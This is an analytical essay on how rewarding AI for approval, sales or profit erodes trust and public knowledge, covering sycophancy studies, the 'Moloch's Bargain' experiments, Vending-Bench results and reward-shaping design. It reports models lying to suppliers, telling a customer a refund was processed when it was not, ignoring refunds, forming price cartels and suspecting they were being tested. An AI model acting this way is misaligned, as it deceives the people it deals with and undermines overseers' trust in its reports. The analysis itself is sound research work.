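When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, many users complained that it was cold, and some said they had lost a friend. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers, then removed it from ChatGPT permanently on 13 February 2026. By then only 0.1% of users chose it each day, according to The Decoder, but more than 20,000 people had signed petitions, including some against its removal. Silberling (2026) notes in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* that GPT-4o was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy.

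GPT-4o's users may have been attached to its warmth more than to its agreement. OpenAI (2026) says some wanted it for creative work. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI took users' liking for that warmth into account in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and lets users set how warm the newer models sound. Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggest that warmth needn't do harm. When they varied the tone of the replies separately from the content, a friendlier tone had no significant effect on people's willingness to repair the conflict. By the same evidence, making a sycophantic model sound colder wouldn't fix it.

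OpenAI has since added safety summaries, which are meant to help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time. In OpenAI's internal tests of everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries. That is good news for a company worried about losing users, but it also means that a reward based on users' preferences would give a model no reason to protect people in this way.

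Sycophancy persists across the industry. In November 2026, Губайловский's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* described a Stanford study of how the known weaknesses of language models change over time. Nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, and the newest models hardly ever invented references. But three weaknesses had got worse, including the tendency to agree with the user. The same month, BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* reported a study by UNESCO and University College London in which popular models quickly abandoned established climate science when users pushed back.

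These results don't necessarily contradict OpenAI's claim that its own models have improved. Giving up a fact under pressure and praising someone's behaviour in a quarrel are different failures, and a developer could reduce one without reducing the other. Factual errors are also easier to catch, because a tester can look up the right answer.

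## Models rewarded for sales, votes, attention or profit

OpenAI rewarded ChatGPT for its users' approval. Sellers, political campaigns and influencers compete for a similar kind of approval, and a false claim can help them win it. When researchers tested AI models with sales, votes, attention or profit as the aim, they found more deception in many cases, though not all. They counted deceptive acts but didn't measure whether trust later fell, so the depletion of trust is an inference.

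### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with about eight billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon's descriptions of electronics, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed them to be persuasive but faithful to the source.

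Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played an audience of 20 characters with short biographies, such as Dorothy from the Wizard of Oz. For each product, the model in training wrote two pitches, and every character commented on both and chose one to buy. El and Zou then used these choices in two ways:

- In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the pitch that most of the audience chose, along with the reasoning that led to it.
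- In text feedback, the model also learns to predict the audience's comments on the two pitches.

With either method, a false pitch that wins over most of the audience becomes an example to imitate.

After training, El and Zou had the audience choose between texts by the trained and original models, using 1,024 new products, candidates or articles for each task. A win rate of 50% means training made no difference.

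A stronger model, GPT-4o, checked the texts. It flagged a sales pitch for misrepresentation if the pitch probably amounted to an unfair or deceptive business practice. It flagged a speech or post for "disinformation" only if the text contained a number or quantitative claim that wasn't in the source, which is a much narrower test than the name suggests. El and Zou reviewed 100 of GPT-4o's verdicts by hand and agreed with 88.

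| Task | Model and method | Win rate | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales (misrepresentation) | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| | Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| | Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections (disinformation) | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 5.70% | 6.97% |
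| | Qwen, text feedback | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 54.2% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| | Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media (disinformation) | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 55.4% | 1.66% | 3.97% |
| | Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 52.8% | 7.78% | 6.64% |
| | Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

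GPT-4o also checked the speeches for populist phrases. The share of speeches containing them rose from 26.7% to about 30% for Qwen and from 23.0% to at most 25.0% for Llama. The share of posts that encouraged dangerous or illegal acts rose slightly in all four social media runs but never exceeded 1.9%.

### How strong the evidence is

The paper's abstract reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training runs. Llama's win rate was 6.3 points above 50% after rejection fine-tuning, which raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%. The 14.0% rise came from text feedback. For elections, the abstract similarly combines Llama's 4.9-point gain with harms from a Qwen run that gained only 2.4 points. The social media figures all come from one run.

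The phrase "increase in sales" is also misleading. Each simulated shopper had to buy one of two products, so a better pitch could only take a sale from the other product and could not raise total sales.

The 14.0% rise is small in absolute terms, from about 23 flagged pitches in 1,024 to about 27. It is also very weak evidence of any change, because GPT-4o checked the pitches three times and in two of those rounds flagged 26 pitches each from the original and trained models. The evidence is much stronger for Qwen's social media posts, where the number flagged rose from about 17 to about 49 and varied little between rounds. One article reported that a bombing had killed at least 78 people, and the trained model's post gave the figure as 80.

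Llama, by contrast, invented fewer numbers in its social media posts after training, even though the audience liked the posts more. Before training, it had invented them nearly five times as often as Qwen. Competing for attention therefore doesn't always lead a model to invent more, and the effect may depend on how the model behaved before training.

Most of the gains can't have come from the claims that GPT-4o flagged. Even if all of Qwen's additional flagged posts had won every vote instead of half, they would explain only about 1.6 points of its 7.5-point gain. For Llama's sales pitches after text feedback, the same calculation explains less than 0.2 points of a 5.9-point gain. On these figures, a company could discard the flagged texts and keep nearly all of the benefit. Preserving honesty seems to reduce the seller's gains very little here, unlike preserving the omitted attributes in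 Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

The check may miss exaggeration. In one example, the original model's pitch for a watch case didn't mention the material. After rejection fine-tuning, the model wrote "high-quality materials", which isn't clearly false. After text feedback, it wrote that the case was silicone, which the product description didn't mention.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education level, income and urban or rural home, without biographies. Misrepresentation in sales again rose in all four runs, by 18% on average, and so did populism, by 19%. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell by 5.7%. This version is better evidence of deceptive selling than the abstract's figure. After training with text feedback, Llama's flagged pitches rose from about 25 to 37 in 1,024, and all three counts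 after training were higher than any count before it.

El and Zou also showed 38 people pairs of Llama's product descriptions and asked which would make them more likely to buy. The participants chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the simulated audience's 55.9%, so the model's gain in persuasiveness carried over to humans. But they didn't buy anything and had no chance to discover that a claim was false. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may know enough to penalise invented claims, which could reduce the harm.

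### Running a vending machine for profit

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business, tells already trained models what to maximise and watches what they do. It doesn't train the models, so its results show how a model pursues a target, not how a reward changes the model.

In early tests, the main problem was incompetence. Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025) describes a run in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet thought its orders had arrived when they hadn't yet. Unable to stock its simulated vending machine, it looked for a support team that didn't exist and then announced that the business was closing.

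The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, gives a model $500 and one simulated year to run a vending machine. The model finds suppliers online, negotiates by email, sets prices and keeps the machine stocked. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The model is told that only its bank balance at the end of the year counts. In a competitive version, the Arena, several models run machines at the same location.

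Refunds are the clearest test of how models treat customers, because each one reduces the balance. Claude Opus 4.6 told a customer it had processed a refund when it hadn't, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 paid only $8.54 in refunds across six Arena games. In one of them, it reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money because there was no clear penalty. GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. If that is also the total for six games, it averaged about $109 a game, roughly 1% of what the model earned in a year on its own.

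Models also lied to suppliers to get lower prices. Opus 4.6 told a supplier that it was a loyal, exclusive customer while also ordering from competitors, and got a 40% price cut, according to the website Claude World. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how Opus 5.5 took about 21% off its real purchase prices and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the reduced prices. In another run, it claimed to be paying $1.00 for a soda that cost it $1.35, and the new supplier matched the false price.

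Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. The definition is this strict because models often recall prices incorrectly.

### Do newer models behave better?

Newer models don't consistently behave better. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found none of the lying of earlier Claude models, though Opus 4.8 still fixed prices with its rivals. When it refused to do something unethical, it seemed to do so to avoid the consequences. It also earned much less than its predecessor. It sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers and often left its vending machine mostly empty, so honesty wasn't the obvious cause of the lower earnings.

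Twelve days later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported a partial regression. Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a competing offer and reasoned that it could skip paying a customer because customers were part of the simulation. In other business simulations, it formed price cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8.

By September 2026, the results were as follows. The balances come from models playing alone, while some of the conduct comes from the Arena.

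| Model | Average final balance | What Andon Labs found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented rival bids, ignored refund requests and took part in price cartels |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments and refused most refunds |
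| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected price-fixing about thirty times |

GPT-6 Astra earned the most and never lied, so a high score doesn't require deception. There is also room to earn much more without it. Epoch AI, a research group, cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 a year, four times what Astra made. But GPT-6 Sol, from the same developer, did lie, so a developer's record with one model is a poor guide to how its next model will behave.

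General safety tests may also be a poor guide. The Japanese site TechFeed notes that five days before Andon Labs published its findings, Anthropic had reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. The model may have detected that the vending business was simulated and treated cheating as harmless. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs is not much reassured by this explanation, because nobody has established that models can reliably distinguish a simulation from a real business.

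### Deceptive acts and lost trust

Agents in Vending-Bench do things that would probably drive away a real business's customers, but the benchmark doesn't show customers leaving. Andon Labs says that sales depend on factors such as the day of the week, season, weather and price, and that Arena customers almost always choose the cheapest option. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 suspected that it was in a test and recalled from the original paper that each product has a base level of sales, a reference price and a price elasticity, which is how strongly demand responds to price. None of these descriptions mentions the treatment of earlier customers as a factor in sales.

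If an agent's past treatment of customers really has no effect on later sales, Opus 5 was right that ignoring refund requests carried no penalty, because the simulation has no stock of trust to deplete. An agent that refuses refunds may be short-sighted, or it may have correctly worked out how the game is scored, and the final balance doesn't show which.

More deceptive acts probably mean less trust, but counting the acts doesn't measure how much trust is lost. To estimate that, researchers would need to know how many people discover the deception, how much less they trust the agent afterwards and how quickly their trust recovers. The supplier that matched Opus 5.5's invented price lost money but may never find out the price was invented, in which case its trust won't fall. A business that refuses a refund may lose the customer for good without having lied.

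The counts do measure how far people ought to trust an agent. A reader who accepted every number in Qwen's posts would be misled by one post in 60 before text feedback and about one in 21 after it. The counts don't show whether readers would notice and become more sceptical. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments trusted the sycophantic model more, so researchers can't assume that trust falls when a model becomes less trustworthy.

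### Letting customers come back

A better test would include customers who remember how the agent treated them. El and Zou's setup could be extended so that the shopper who bought the "silicone" watch case learns what it was really made of, then chooses between new pitches from the same seller and from an honest one. If shoppers began to doubt both, the dishonest seller would have depleted a stock of trust that all sellers share.

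Suppose a refund in the vending business costs $4. A customer who gets it keeps buying and brings in $1 of profit a week, while one who doesn't get it never returns. The refund pays for itself if more than four weeks of the year remain, so an agent that maximizes only its final balance should pay refunds for most of the year and stop in the last four weeks. If an agent did that, researchers would learn that it treated customers' trust only as a source of sales. If it refused refunds from the start, it would have either failed to learn that refunds lead to later sales or ignored it.

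One existing test, Bansal and colleagues' simulated food wholesaler, has returning customers. But they react to missing goods, so the test provides little evidence about how an agent behaves when it can gain from a lie that customers may discover later.

A simulation also can't show how much trust real customers lose, because its designers decide how strongly the simulated customers react. Linden and colleagues had the same problem when they assumed the size of the pollution effect from bad ads. Measuring the loss requires real customers and enough time to see whether they return.

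Andon Labs has already let agents deal with real customers. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which three models each started five businesses with real money. All 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with an average loss of only $89 per business, although it sold nothing. The test rules required easy refunds, and 77 hours is too short to learn much about whether customers come back.

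The company's office vending machines are a more promising place to study lost trust. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that AI agents were running seven of them at AI and AI-adjacent companies, where many of the same people presumably pass the machine every working day. Researchers could randomly assign some machines to agents that aim only for profit and others to agents that must also honour every valid refund, then track each customer's purchases for several months. Seven machines are too few for a precise estimate, but researchers would learn more about lost trust from a rough estimate than from collecting more examples of agents lying.

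## Shared knowledge and training data: a common stock that AI draws on

Chatbots learned from public websites, including Wikipedia and Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. The people who write for these sites aren't any AI developer's customers, and when they stop writing, no developer's accounts show a loss. The owner of a vending machine, by contrast, can at least find out whether customers come back.

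Shared knowledge gets depleted in other ways than a fishery does, since a page is still there after a model trains on it. Pages go out of date while fewer people write new ones, owners close their sites to outsiders, and machine-written text of uncertain quality mixes with the rest.

### Why no developer's reward records the loss

When a programmer asks a question on Stack Overflow, the question and often an answer are public, whereas a conversation with a chatbot is private. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) describes an older version of the problem, the "paradox of re-use". Wikipedia supplies facts for the summaries in Google's search results, which give people less reason to visit Wikipedia.

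The chatbot's reward depends on whether the user liked the answer. Even a developer that cared about the long run would count only its own share of the damage. Suppose a public answer that nobody writes costs all developers and readers $10 in total, including $2 for one large developer. If answering the question privately is worth $5 to that developer and its user, they will answer it privately, although the total loss is twice the gain.

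The developer may even benefit overall, because its users' conversations are training data that competitors can't get. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that an online commons could turn into a private database.

### The fall in Stack Overflow questions

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues measured ChatGPT's effect by comparing weekly posts on Stack Overflow with posts on four similar sites where ChatGPT was a weaker substitute. Two were for mathematics, which ChatGPT was then bad at. The other two were Russian and Chinese programming sites, in countries where ChatGPT wasn't officially available. Activity on all five sites had moved similarly before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

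Six months later, Stack Overflow had lost about 25% of its posts relative to the other sites. The loss averaged 15% over the six months because people took up ChatGPT gradually. The researchers consider 25% a lower bound, since some users of the comparison sites had switched to ChatGPT too. Newcomers and experts both posted less, and the votes that posts received hardly changed, so ChatGPT wasn't displacing only bad questions.

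The decline then went much further. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) gives these counts from the site's public database:

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT released) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The recent figures are less certain than they look. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) uses counts taken from the same database in August and gives 3,314 for December 2025. Both figures are at least 96% below the November 2022 level. The database also leaves out deleted questions, and people have had longer to delete old ones, so the true fall is probably a little steeper.

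AI isn't the only cause of Stack Overflow's decline, which The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates to around 2014. Many newcomers found the site unfriendly, and PPC Land cites research in which 49% of a sample of new users' posts were closed, ignored or voted down without explanation. But the site still received over 1.3 million questions in 2022, so hostility alone can't explain the collapse that followed. It may have made people quicker to leave once they had an alternative. The comparison with other sites can't show how much of the later fall is due to AI, because chatbots have since become good at mathematics too.

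### Which questions disappeared

The loss would be small if the only questions people had stopped asking were ones the site had already answered. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used an AI model to grade the difficulty of 54,600 questions about the programming language Python. Basic questions made up about 33% of the total before ChatGPT and 7% three years after its release, while the share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. Han and colleagues conclude that AI erodes easy knowledge first while more complex knowledge persists.

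If the Python shares hold for the whole site, the number of advanced questions still fell by about 86%, from roughly 16,000 a month in November 2022 to 2,200 in December 2025. Their share rose because the number of easier questions fell even faster.

Some of this discussion could have moved elsewhere. Han and colleagues cite work that found no comparable decline on Reddit, which is more social. *Coding Alone?* found that on GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code, the link between how much work people produce and how much they take part in public exchanges has weakened. That does not fit well with the idea that Stack Overflow's discussions simply moved to GitHub.

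Stack Overflow's archive still holds about 24 million questions and 36 million answers. A company executive, quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), argues that people mistake a change in how programmers access knowledge for the disappearance of the knowledge itself. This is a fair point about the existing stock, though the company sells licences to the archive and so has an interest in making it. New questions keep the stock current, and without them, as PPC Land notes, the archive increasingly describes an older generation of tools.

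So far the shortage hasn't stopped AI models from getting better at programming. They can run code to check whether it works, so they depend less on people's answers than they do in most subjects.

### Wikipedia's readers

According to Pew Research Center, the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, reported in October 2025 that human page views were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024. Wikimedia blames AI and search summaries, and Search Engine Journal's *Wikipedia Traffic Down As AI Answers Rise* reports that the foundation also named social platforms as a likely cause.

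Wikimedia found the 8% fall in readership only after it investigated some unusually heavy traffic, discovered bots designed to pass as people, and recounted traffic for March to August 2025 with better bot detection. If similar bots went unnoticed in 2024, the true fall is smaller.

A University of Washington paper isolates one cause, the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that AI Overviews reduced visits to Wikipedia from search engines by about 5%, and that Google disputes the measure. Other sites may lose more. PPC Land describes a randomised experiment with 1,065 Chrome users, where AI Overviews cut clicks to outside websites by 39.8% on searches where they appeared. Users didn't rate their experience any higher with AI Overviews.

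Fewer readers don't automatically mean worse articles, but Wikimedia worries that they will mean fewer volunteers and donors, who start out as visitors, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) cites some evidence that writing suffers too. Lyu and colleagues found that people read and wrote fewer Wikipedia articles on subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute.

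### Sites that close their doors

Bots and other automated visitors viewed Wikipedia pages more than 88 billion times in 2025, by Pew's count. They use a site's servers but don't edit or donate. Website owners can respond by telling crawlers, the programs that collect pages, to stay out, or by banning AI training in their terms of use. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) called the result a rapid decline of the "AI data commons".

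Some owners have gone to court, including Reddit, which sued Anthropic in June 2025 for allegedly training on Reddit's content without permission. Reddit's executives have also considered whether supplying Google is still worth it.

The knowledge survives such restrictions, and people can usually still read it. But a rule against all crawlers also shuts out archives and academic researchers, and small developers may not be able to afford a licence. One company's heavy crawling can therefore deprive others of access, which is another loss that its reward doesn't measure.

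### Model collapse

As people write less and machines write more, new models increasingly learn from the output of old ones. Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that this can make models worse with each generation. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes this decline, called model collapse, mainly to a gradual loss of information about the real data. Rare cases disappear first, because a sample of a model's output often contains none of them.

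The simplest case is a bell curve. Suppose adults' heights follow one with an average of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm. Draw 100 heights from it, fit a new bell curve to them, draw 100 heights from the new curve, and so on. The usual measure of spread is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. A sample's own mean always fits its points slightly better than the true mean does, so the fitted variance is on average 1% too small:

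expected variance after *t* rounds = original variance × 0.99^*t*

After 100 rounds, about 37% of the variance is left, so the standard deviation is about 6 cm. On the original curve, one person in 370 is shorter than 140 cm or taller than 200 cm. On the narrower curve, if it is still centred on 170 cm, about one person in 1.4 million is.

A few runs in which the curve happens to stay wide pull the average up to 37%. In a typical run, only about 13% of the variance is left. Correcting the 1% error in each round keeps the average at 100%, but the variance in a typical run still shrinks to about 36% of its original value.

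### Keeping the original data

The example assumes that each generation throws the old data away. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) argues that real developers don't have to do this. It finds that if synthetic data accumulates alongside the original data, errors no longer grow without limit and collapse doesn't occur.

The bell curve shows why. If each round's 100 heights are added to a pool that includes the original 100, and the next curve is fitted to the whole pool, the expected variance falls by 1% in the first round, a quarter of 1% in the second, a ninth of 1% in the third and so on. It never drops below about 98.4% of the original.

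Training that avoids collapse can still produce a worse model. By round 100 the original heights make up only 1% of the pool. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites work by Kazdan and colleagues in which a model trained on such a pool did worse than one trained only on real data. Adding fresh real data in every round or keeping the synthetic share small also prevents collapse.

The two sides were describing different situations, and both results hold. It is still unclear which situation the web resembles. Nobody is deleting the old pages, so complete replacement is unrealistic. But old pages can't describe a software library released last year, and if people no longer write about it, most new text about it will come from machines. Acemoglu and colleagues argued in February 2026 that the answer depends on whether a model's output can be verified. Where it can, synthetic data can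 add real knowledge. Open-ended text usually has no such test, so they expect synthetic data there to supplement human writing at best.

### A model of knowledge collapse

Acemoglu and colleagues also ask what happens to people's own knowledge when AI gives good advice. Their model rests on four assumptions:

- A good decision needs general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. Knowing the case is worth nothing without the general knowledge.
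- People acquire both kinds through the same effort. They make this effort for the sake of their own case, and what they add to general knowledge mostly benefits others.
- AI gives advice about the particular case and adds nothing to general knowledge.
- General knowledge goes out of date, because the world changes.

The stock of general knowledge is the precision with which people know the current state of the world. From one generation to the next it follows

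1 / next stock = 1 / (stock + contributions) + drift

where drift is the speed at which the world changes. Suppose the stock is 4 and drift is 0.05. Contributions of 1 per generation keep it at 4. If AI advice makes people learn half as much, contributions fall to 0.5, and the next generation has a stock of about 3.7. If contributions stay at 0.5, the stock eventually settles at about 2.9.

Contributions may keep falling. General knowledge makes learning about one's own case more useful, so as the stock shrinks, people have less reason to learn and contribute less again. Whether the decline ends in collapse depends on how strongly effort responds to its payoff. The critical elasticity is 4, at which a 1% drop in the payoff cuts effort by 4%.

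The number 4 comes from comparing the effort people make with the effort needed to maintain a very small stock. When such a stock shrinks to a tenth of its size, the effort needed to maintain it falls to about a hundredth. People's actual effort falls only to a tenth if the elasticity is 2, so the stock recovers, but it falls to a thousandth if the elasticity is 6, so the stock runs out.

| Elasticity of effort | Accuracy of AI advice | Starting stock | Long-run result |
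|---|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | Any level | Anything above zero | A positive stock, smaller the more accurate the AI |
| Above 4 | Below a threshold | Above a tipping point | A high stock |
| Above 4 | Below a threshold | Below the tipping point | Collapse to zero |
| Above 4 | Above the threshold | Any level | Collapse to zero |

More accurate AI raises the tipping point, while better sharing of what people learn lowers it. Wellbeing is highest when AI is moderately accurate, because beyond that level the loss of general knowledge outweighs the benefit of better advice.

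### When the stock recovers

If the elasticity is above 4 and the AI is too accurate, Acemoglu and colleagues propose a two-step policy. A regulator first suspends AI advice, so that people learn for themselves and the stock grows. It then allows the advice back with a permanent cap on accuracy. This works only if the stock is still above the tipping point that would apply without AI, because below that point knowledge keeps shrinking even during the suspension.

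Other conditions help without restricting AI. Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the model, says that where people can't easily cut back on learning, as in professions with mandatory training, AI erodes shared knowledge but doesn't eliminate it. Better pooling of knowledge always helps, though with diminishing returns. In a very large community, each tenfold increase in the number of people who share knowledge raises the AI accuracy the community can tolerate by only about the same amount.

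The model is theoretical, and its worst outcomes depend on an elasticity that nobody has measured. An elasticity above 4 seems high for people who must learn in order to keep their jobs, and more plausible for unpaid contributions to a forum. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) makes the same criticism about measurement and adds that the proposed suspension is politically infeasible. It also objects to the assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge. This objection seems the most serious, since AI has already solved major open problems in mathematics.

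Acemoglu and colleagues partly anticipated this. When they let AI supply some general knowledge of its own, the stock never reaches zero, but more accurate AI advice still lowers it. Robbins argues in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that including older people in the model would change the results about collapse. Each generation in the model lives for a single period, so no older people are around to pass on what they know.

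*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a related model, in which AI learns from people who have learned from AI. In this model, if the AI updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data reliably improves what people learn. Systems trained on local or specialised data do reliably improve learning, and replacing them with one global system makes learning worse on at least one subject.

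### Paying for new contributions

Sites now get money back mainly by licensing their data. OpenAI signed a partnership with Stack Overflow in 2024. According to PPC Land, Reddit earned $36 million from data licences in one quarter and $549 million from advertising. Stack Overflow is in a weaker position because its contributors publish under open licences, and few buyers will pay much for the under a thousand new questions it gets each month.

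A licence fee compensates the owner of a site, but it replenishes the stock only if it leads people to write more. Hartwick's rule, under which a country invests all of its oil rent in new capital, suggests by analogy that sites should spend the fees on getting new contributions. Sites could pay writers directly, but paying per post would repeat the fault of paying per ticket, and a contributor could collect the money by pasting in a chatbot's answers. Stack Overflow banned such answers soon after ChatGPT appeared, but Han and colleagues note that enforcement is imperfect. It would be better to pay for answers to questions that current models get wrong, and only after an expert has confirmed each answer.

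Synthetic data can also add to the stock if something checks it first. Acemoglu and colleagues give the examples of games, where the rules decide who won, and formal proofs, which a computer can verify. Checking removes errors but doesn't bring back rare cases. In the bell-curve example, rejecting impossible heights would not restore the very tall people that the narrowed curve no longer produces. Developers would still have to look for such cases deliberately or keep the human data that contains them.

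The chatbot conversations that replaced Stack Overflow may be the easiest source of new public knowledge. When a chatbot and a programmer solve a new problem together, the solution now stays with the chatbot's developer. With the programmer's consent, the developer could publish it, along with evidence that it worked. This kind of pooling always helps in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, but a developer has little reason to go first because it would be giving competitors the data that sets it apart.

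## Writing a stock into an agent's objective

No developer has much reason to protect public programming knowledge while others bear most of the loss. A company that does want its agent to protect a stock could reward the agent according to changes in the stock, set a minimum level that the agent may not trade away, score output and the stock so that a surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of the other, or penalise side effects in general. Each design rests on a different assumption about how far output can substitute for the stock.

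The support agent can illustrate all of them if we also let it rebuild lost trust by calling customers back. Suppose trust starts at its maximum of 100.

| Way of working | Tickets closed per day | Change in trust per day |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 | 0 |
| Hasty | 14 | −2 |
| Repair | 8 | +2, up to the maximum |

### Paying for changes in the stock

The most direct design adds a fixed amount to the agent's reward for each point of trust it gains and subtracts the same amount for each point it loses. If each point is worth 3 tickets, careful work again earns more reward than hasty work. This design applies the genuine savings calculation to the agent's reward. It fits weak sustainability because enough tickets can make up for any loss of trust.

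The catch appears when the agent can refill the stock. If the agent doesn't discount later rewards, the payments over a whole episode add up to

price × (final trust − initial trust)

because every level in between enters the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Suppose the agent works hastily for 10 days and then spends 10 days on repair. Trust falls to 80 and returns to 100, so the payments cancel out, and the agent has closed 220 tickets instead of the 200 it would have closed by careful work. Alternating hasty and repair days would also earn 220, and trust would never fall below 98. The reward is the same for both plans, although under the first one customers spend most of the month dealing with a company they trust less.

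In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) found the same property in a model of animals. Their animal earns reward by moving its body closer to a healthy state, for instance by eating when its blood sugar is low. Without discounting, two courses of action that begin and end in the same state earn the same total reward, even if one endangers the animal's life on the way. With any discounting, the course that earns the most reward also has the smallest discounted sum of deviations from the healthy state.

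Discounting helps the support agent in the same way, but perhaps not enough. With a discount factor γ and an endless horizon, the payments are worth the same as interest of

(1 − γ) × price

on each point of trust the agent holds at the end of each day, less a constant that depends only on where trust started. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a price of 3 tickets, the interest is 0.03 tickets per point per day. The 20-day dip costs the agent about 5.5 tickets in lost interest, and the extra tickets it closes are worth about 21, so it still runs trust down.

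A company that sets a reward rate for changes in trust therefore also sets a daily penalty for low trust, probably without noticing. If a temporary dip does more harm than 0.03 tickets per point per day, the company should reward the agent each day for the level of trust, at a rate it chooses deliberately.

### A similar bonus that protects nothing

Engineers often add a bonus to a reward to help an agent learn faster, which they call reward shaping, but a careless bonus can teach the wrong behaviour. In a 1998 experiment, Randløv and Alstrøm gave an agent a bonus for riding a bicycle towards a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect the bonus repeatedly. A company that rewarded an agent for gains in trust but didn't penalise losses would similarly encourage it to lose and regain trust.

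Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. Give each state of the world a number Φ, and add a bonus of

γΦ(next state) − Φ(state)

This bonus never changes which behaviour is best because, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains, the discounted bonuses over T steps add up to γ^T × Φ(last state) − Φ(first state). The agent can't affect the first state, and the γ^T term shrinks towards zero as T grows if Φ is bounded. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that an agent can still earn positive bonuses on single steps around a loop, but it can't raise its total by going round.

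Now let Φ be 3 × trust, with a discount factor of 0.99. At full trust, the bonus is 297 − 300 = −3 on a careful day and 291.06 − 300 = −8.94 on a hasty one, a difference of 5.94 tickets. But once trust is at 98, the bonus on each careful day is −2.94 instead of −3. Over an endless horizon, the discounted value of that extra 0.06 a day is 0.06 × 99 = 5.94. This cancels the lower bonus from the hasty day, and the agent keeps the 4 extra tickets.

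The payment for changes in trust equals the shaping bonus plus the interest, which is (1 − γ) × price × the next day's trust. If an engineer used the shaping formula to protect trust, the logs would show a charge for every hasty day, but the best behaviour would not change. Ng and colleagues also proved that a bonus of any other form may change the best behaviour, unless one knows more about the environment. They meant this as a caution for engineers who want to speed up learning, but a company trying to protect a stock needs the best behaviour to change.

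### Setting a floor

In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent maximises one quantity while keeping others within limits. The company might ask the agent for as many tickets as possible over 20 days, as long as trust never falls below 80. This design fits strong sustainability because no number of tickets can justify letting trust fall below that limit.

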